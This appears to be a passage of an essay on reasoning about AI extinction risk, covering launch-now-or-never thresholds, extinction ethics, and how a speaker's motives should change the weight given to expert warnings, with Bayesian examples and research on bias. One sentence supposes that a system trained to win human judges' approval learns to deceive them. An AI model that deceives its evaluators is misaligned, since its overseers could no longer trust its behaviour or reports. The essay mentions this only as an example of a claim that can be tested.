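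Some of their projects would also become pointless. A researcher looking for a cure for cancer might give up, because the work may take longer than her lifetime and much of its value lies in helping future patients. Scheffler thinks people could also give up many efforts to reform institutions, protect the environment or advance science. He is less sure about art and scholarship. He stresses that he is guessing how people would react, and that some may not share his attitudes.

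In a later case in the book, nobody dies violently and everyone lives a normal life, but nobody can have children. Scheffler expects widespread apathy and despair. One critic answers that people might find enough other worthwhile projects to make their lives just as good, although they could still reasonably regret that nobody would come after them.

Scheffler's argument reveals another weakness in the comparison with surgery. A patient who dies on the operating table leaves behind her family, her colleagues and perhaps her unfinished work. If AI kills everyone, it ends those too. Suppose a woman values humanity's survival after her death as much as k extra years of her own life, and humanity would survive without superintelligence. Her now-or-never threshold would be

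1 − (40 + k) / (1,400 + k)

The threshold is 91% if k is 100 and 49% if k is 1,400. She would have to care a great deal about humanity's survival to reject the gamble on these grounds alone. A much longer life would also let her finish some projects she would otherwise have to leave to others, which counts in favour of launching.

### Is extinction worse than everyone's death?

Philosophers disagree about whether human extinction would be bad beyond the suffering and deaths it caused. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. On "equivalence views", only the process can be bad, so humanity's disappearance would be no tragedy if everyone freely chose not to have children. On "further-loss views", the state would also be bad, because future people would never live or because art,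 science and other human achievements would end. "Pro-extinctionists" think a world without humans would be better, though most of them oppose killing anyone to bring it about.

A further-loss view can justify much longer delays than Bostrom's model does. Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion people could live on Earth over the next ten million years. If all those lives count, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth 5 trillion of them, or 625 times the number of people alive today. The deaths of living people during a delay would hardly affect the calculation, and the 80-year-old might consider that a serious fault. The main reason to hurry would be the danger that something else would wipe out humanity first.

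A reader can reject further-loss views and give no weight to future generations, yet still think Bostrom's gamble wrong. Torres holds a qualified equivalence view and doubts that superintelligence is as dangerous as its critics claim. Torres nevertheless says that violent extinction would cause so much suffering and death that we may have very strong reasons to prevent it. On a version of the equivalence view that Torres takes from the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, allowing extinction is acceptable if it does nothing to living people against their will. A launch that killed people who had never agreed to the risk would not meet that condition, even if it raised average life expectancy.

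### Acceptable is not the same as unlikely

In Bostrom's condition, the prospect of a longer or better life raises the threshold but doesn't change x. Suppose that the women of 80 and 25 both put x at 50%, that success would add 20 years to their lives, and that they must launch now or never. The older woman should accept the gamble because her threshold is 67%, and the younger should refuse because hers is 25%, but neither has a reason to change her estimate of x.

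The older woman could easily move from "this risk is worth taking" to "this risk is small", since hope of a longer life can bias a forecast. The phrase "safe enough" makes this mistake easier because it can mean either that a catastrophe is unlikely or that the possible benefit justifies the danger. The younger woman could make the opposite mistake and raise her estimate of the risk because the idea of taking it appals her.

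The comparison with surgery also makes it easy to mistake the highest risk worth accepting for an estimate of the actual risk. A surgeon can quote death rates from earlier operations, but nobody has launched superintelligence. Bostrom's tables cover initial risks from 1% to 99% without showing which is right. He also assumes the rates of safety progress, so someone who wants a particular launch date can choose a rate that produces it.

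The older woman can check whether her hope of a longer life is biasing her risk estimate by imagining an equally capable AI that would bring no medical benefits. She would have less reason to launch it, but her estimate of the chance that it would kill everyone should stay the same. If the estimate rises, her hope was probably lowering the original one.

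## When is a person's motive a reason to discount what they say about AI risk?

An executive who owns shares in an AI company may still be right about AI, and so may a campaigner whose salary depends on public alarm. Their motives matter when listeners have to take their word for something, but much less when they give reasons that listeners can check.

### Arguments and testimony

The genetic fallacy is rejecting a claim only because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a dream while he dozed by the fire. Dreams are an unreliable source of chemical theories, but other chemists could test the idea, and it turned out to be right.

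People can test an argument about AI in the same way. Suppose a researcher argues that a system trained to win high marks from human judges will learn to deceive them whenever deception earns more marks. Anyone can check whether her conclusion follows and whether trained systems behave this way, and her shares don't affect either answer.

A person who says only that she has studied AI risk for years and thinks the danger is serious is offering testimony. Her statement is evidence because she would probably have said something else if the danger were slight. A motive to say the same thing even if the danger were slight weakens that evidence, so it is not a fallacy to ask what she stands to gain.

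Most arguments about AI contain some testimony, since few readers can repeat an experiment on a company's unreleased model. Even honest people can give a one-sided picture. *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (Ballantyne 2015) mentions a juror who knows that a lawyer will look for experts who favour her client. The juror may discount an expert's testimony even if the expert is unbiased, because the lawyer wouldn't have called one who disagreed. An author's motive is a good reason to look for evidence that the author left out, although it can't make a valid argument invalid.

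### What a warning is worth

Imagine an unbiased expert who examines a new AI system. If the risk is high, there is an 80% chance that she will issue a warning, and if it is low, there is a 20% chance. Her warning therefore has a likelihood ratio of

0.8 / 0.2 = 4

in favour of high risk. Her silence has a ratio of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25.

Now suppose there is a 50% chance that she would warn whatever she found, perhaps because her funding depends on public concern. The ratio for a warning falls to

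(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5

If there is instead a 50% chance that she would stay silent whatever she found, perhaps to keep her job, the ratio for a warning is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.4 / 0.1 = 4

She will warn less often, but her warnings are as informative as an unbiased expert's. Her silence is less informative, with a ratio of 0.6 / 0.9, or 0.67. The table shows how a listener who starts with a 10% credence that the risk is high should respond.

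| Expert | Ratio for a warning | Credence after a warning | Ratio for silence | Credence after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 4 | 31% | 0.25 | 3% |
| 50% chance of warning regardless | 1.5 | 14% | 0.25 | 3% |
| 50% chance of silence regardless | 4 | 31% | 0.67 | 7% |

In general, let b be the probability that the expert's motive alone decides what she says, and let h and l be the chances that she would otherwise warn if the risk were high or low. The ratio for a warning that serves her interest is

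(b + (1 − b)h) / (b + (1 − b)l)

and for a warning against her interest it is

(1 − b)h / (1 − b)l = h / l

A motive therefore makes a statement it favours weaker evidence, but doesn't weaken the opposite statement. If b is 1, the person would always warn, and the first ratio falls to 1 but no lower. Their warning is then no evidence of either danger or safety, so a listener who feels reassured by it has discounted it too much.

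The rule also treats a statement against interest as no stronger evidence than an unbiased expert's statement, which is less credit than people often give it. It can be stronger evidence if the motive makes the speaker demand more evidence before she speaks. Suppose an employee would lose her shares by speaking out, and the chance that she speaks out is 40% if the risk is high and 2% if it is low. Her warning then has a likelihood ratio of 20. But this depends on her being able to tell the two situations apart.

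Agreement among people with the same motive can be weaker evidence than a single person's warning. Suppose ten experts work at one organisation, and there is a 50% chance that its culture would lead all of them to warn whatever they found. Otherwise each judges independently and, as before, has an 80% chance of warning if the risk is high and a 20% chance if it is low. The probability that all ten warn is then 55% if the risk is high and 50% if it is low, a ratio of only 1.1, compared with 1.5 for a single expert's warning. Ten independent experts would all warn only about 11% of the time even if the risk were high, so unanimity suggests that the culture is responsible. If one of the ten had stayed silent, the culture couldn't have been responsible, and the ratio would have been about 65,000. Real experts read the same papers and influence one another, so the ratio would be smaller in practice,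 but a few public dissenters can still make the majority more believable.

### When both sides can tell the same story

People who argue about AI risk online often object to explaining a view by the motives of those who hold it, because it is too easy to explain the opposite view the same way. For example, one person says experts exaggerate the danger to make their work seem important, and another says developers play it down because they want profits and admiration. Either explanation could be used in an argument about nuclear war or climate change with only a few words changed.

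This is a good objection to critics who would have found a motive whatever the expert had said. But it doesn't follow that opposite motives cancel out. Suppose a company scientist has a 25% chance of warning whatever she finds, because danger makes the product sound powerful, and a 25% chance of keeping quiet whatever she finds, because danger attracts regulators. Her warning has a likelihood ratio of 0.65 / 0.35, or 1.9, and her silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.54. Both are weaker evidence than a warning or silence from an unbiased expert.

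Others reply that motivated reasoning is so common that refusing to mention it also distorts the debate, and the scientist's case supports them. They accept that accusing only one side sounds hostile and could polarise people, so some suggest always naming the motives on both sides. People who warn about AI may feel loyal to their group or want to be proved right, but many also love technology and would be relieved to conclude that AI was safe to build.

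Checking whether a speaker's statements vary helps show how large b is, which a list of her motives doesn't settle. An evaluator who has passed some AI systems and failed others is evidently responding to something about the systems. One who has issued the same warning about every system may have been right each time, but listeners will learn little from her next warning because they already expected it.

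### Dismissing an opponent as biased

Ballantyne calls rejecting what someone says by attributing a bias to them "debunking". He points out that anyone could use one tempting form of debunking against any opponent, including people who know far more than they do. The debunker reasons that their own view is correct, that their opponent is just as clever and well informed, and that only bias can explain the opponent's mistake.

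Inferring bias is more reasonable when someone rejects overwhelming evidence, as members of the Flat Earth Society do. Neither side has evidence that strong about whether AI will cause human extinction.

A better method is to identify something known to distort judgement. Ballantyne borrows an example from the philosopher David Christensen, in which a woman at a school music contest thinks Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man beside her thinks the opposite, and then she learns that he is Aksel's father. She can discount his opinion without relying on her own view of the performances. But if he were a professional judge who had trained himself not to favour his own students, the charge of bias would be much weaker. The accuser therefore has to search for anything that might counteract the bias, and Ballantyne doubts that people usually do. She must also check that the same bias doesn't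 affect her. For example, a safety researcher who dismisses a developer's reassurances because his salary depends on AI has to consider whether her own salary biases her.

Ballantyne concludes that people can seldom debunk their opponents in difficult disputes, and should hold their controversial beliefs less confidently. His conclusion may be too strong, because a listener can give a speaker's claims less weight without establishing that she is biased. In the calculation above, the 50% could represent the listener's own uncertainty about whether the expert is biased. The listener still needs a fair estimate of b, and people sometimes expect others to be more biased than they are, according to research by Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich that Ballantyne cites. If b is really 20%, a warning has a ratio of 2.3. A cynic who thinks b is 80% will use a ratio of 1.1, and so will barely change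 his mind when a fairly reliable expert warns him.

### The bias blind spot

People tend to see less bias in themselves than in others. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross asked 24 Stanford students how strongly they and the average American showed eight biases, such as taking credit for success and blaming circumstances for failure. The questionnaire called each one an "effect" or "tendency" rather than a "bias". On a scale from 1 to 9, the students gave themselves an average of 5.31 and the average American 6.75.

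They might have been right, since students at a selective university could be better reasoners than most people. So the researchers asked 30 students in the following year's class to compare themselves with their classmates. The gap was smaller, at 5.05 to 5.85, and only four of the eight biases showed a significant difference when tested separately. Students didn't claim to be less prone than their classmates to procrastination, fear of public speaking or overoptimistic deadlines, which people tend to notice in themselves eventually. A survey of 76 travellers at San Francisco airport found a similar pattern.

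Knowing about a bias didn't help people much to see it in themselves. In a second study, participants who had rated themselves better than average read how this tendency could have affected their ratings, but still insisted the ratings were accurate. In a third, participants took a test and then judged how valid it was. They thought their peers' self-serving judgements were biased but saw no bias in their own, which were just as self-serving.

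Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021), in *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*, repeated two of these experiments with 969 people in all. Participants again rated themselves as less biased than others, by about one standard deviation. Unlike the Stanford students, they also claimed fewer ordinary shortcomings than other people, though by only about a third of a standard deviation. FORRT's *The Bias Blind Spot*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists the overall result as mixed.

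Ballantyne attributes the blind spot partly to people judging others by their behaviour but themselves by looking inward, where a biased judgement feels the same as an unbiased one. Someone who remembers trying hard to be fair may take that effort as proof that she succeeded.

He compares her to a pilot flying so high that she may be short of oxygen. Lack of oxygen impairs reasoning without making it feel impaired. When the physiologist J. S. Haldane experimented on himself in a low-pressure chamber, he felt quite sure of his sanity and realised only afterwards that he had lost it. The pilot needs an oxygen detector. Repeating her fuel calculations isn't enough, because the same impaired brain would be checking them. A forecaster who rereads her case for a 1% or 50% risk and finds it convincing is in a similar position.

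### A suspect cause for one's own belief

Explaining why a person holds a belief sometimes justifies the belief. In *You just believe that because*, the philosopher Roger White (2010) gives the example of someone who believes that a friend's baby is a boy because they remember that the baby's name is Owen. The memory causes the belief and is also a good reason for it.

Other causes have nothing to do with whether a belief is true. The philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study in 1961. He later noticed that Oxford graduates of his generation tended to accept a distinction between statements true by their meaning alone and statements true because of facts about the world. Harvard graduates tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen suspected that he accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, and having gone there was no reason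 to think the distinction sound.

Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, calls a factor an irrelevant influence on someone's belief if it has affected the belief but has no bearing on its truth. White argued that discovering such an influence is troubling only when it reveals something else troubling, such as disagreement among equally capable people. Vavova seems right to object that everyone might share the same bias, and then nobody would disagree. If dread led all of us to underestimate the risk of extinction, learning this would give each of us reason to revise our estimates, even if they were identical.

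In her main example, you take part in an experiment and read some data on whether pets relieve the suffering of elderly patients. The data convince you. The experimenters then tell you that they used subliminal images to make half the participants misread the data, but they won't say whether you were in that half. You may have read the data correctly, but you can't restore your confidence by looking at them again, because they would seem convincing either way.

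Vavova therefore proposes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good *independent* reason to think they are mistaken. An independent reason doesn't rely on the belief itself or on the arguments for it. Ronald Dworkin had suggested that someone whose upbringing led her to a well-supported belief could count herself lucky. Vavova thinks this fails for the participant, who would be assuming what is in doubt.

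Her principle doesn't make every possible bias a reason for doubt. Everybody might be under some hidden influence, just as everybody might be a brain in a vat. The participant has to revise her belief because she learns there is a 50% chance the experimenters misled her. "You only think that because you work in AI safety" is a weak criticism unless the critic offers evidence that the work distorts people's estimates.

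Comparing people whose jobs were decided by chance can provide evidence that a job has influenced their estimates of AI risk. Suppose a graduate has offers from an AI safety charity and an AI start-up, tosses a coin, and joins the charity. Ten years later she puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%, but finds that people who tossed the same coin and joined start-ups put it at 1% on average. Unless she has independent reason to think that the charity's staff are better informed, she can't justify staying at 20% by saying she was lucky to join people who understood the danger. She has no reason to adopt 1% either, because the comparison doesn't show which group is wrong, so she should settle somewhere in between. If she had joined the charity because she was already worried, she could learn much less from the comparison about how the job had affected her beliefs.

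The evidence is often less clear than this. In *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, Yarandi discusses "gray cases", in which learning about a suspect influence on a belief is worrying but doesn't justify giving up the belief. He argues that such a discovery can still give a person a practical reason to act on the worry. For AI risk, the obvious action is to investigate further.

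### Which remedies work?

The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke doubted that people can usually correct their own biases. Ballantyne explains that to correct a bias, a person must be aware of it, understand how it affects her, want to correct it and be able to.

Disclosing interests is the most familiar remedy, but it can backfire. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of jars of coins seen only from a distance, with suggestions from advisers who had seen the jars up close. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high, and the researchers told some of the estimators this. Disclosure led those advisers to exaggerate more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The estimators discounted the advice, but not by enough, and their estimates were less accurate than when they didn't know about the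 conflict. This doesn't justify hiding an interest in an AI company, since listeners need to know about it to estimate b, but disclosing the interest doesn't make what the speaker says more reliable.

Better evidence supports asking people to consider the opposite. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies of whether it deters murder, one on each side. Telling participants to be fair and unbiased did little to reduce their bias, but telling them to ask whether they would have judged each study the same way if it had reached the opposite result largely removed it. A reader who finds a flaw in an alarming AI experiment can ask whether she would have minded the same flaw in a reassuring one.

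Ballantyne warns that this technique can also backfire, since people who struggle to think of opposing arguments may decide that they were right. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker found in 2002 that people who had to list ten ways in which a historical event could have turned out differently saw the actual outcome as more inevitable. A couple of good counterarguments may therefore correct a bias better than a long list.

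In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together, so that each side can object to the other's bias before seeing the results. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this with 22 people who disagreed about AI risk, and published the results in 2024. The worried group gave a median chance of 20% that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other. They looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds, but they expected one of the best of these to close only about 5% of the gap. The method did commit both sides in advance to what they would count as evidence, which makes it harder for either to explain away an unwelcome result.

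Some of the strongest evidence for using evaluators with no stake in the result comes from pollution control. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so removing the auditors' stake may not explain all of the improvement.

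When an AI company chooses and pays its evaluators, they have much the same incentives as the old auditors. Assigning evaluators at random and paying them centrally could make their reports more trustworthy on questions they can test, such as whether a system can break into a computer network. These changes would help less with estimates of the probability of extinction, because nobody can recheck those estimates.

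Ballantyne would like people to be able to recuse themselves from judgements where they may be biased, as journal editors do, but he is unsure how this could work for beliefs. Nobody can recuse herself from caring whether humanity survives, but an evaluator can have no stake in which answer she gives if her fee and her chance of future work are the same whether she passes or fails the AI system.
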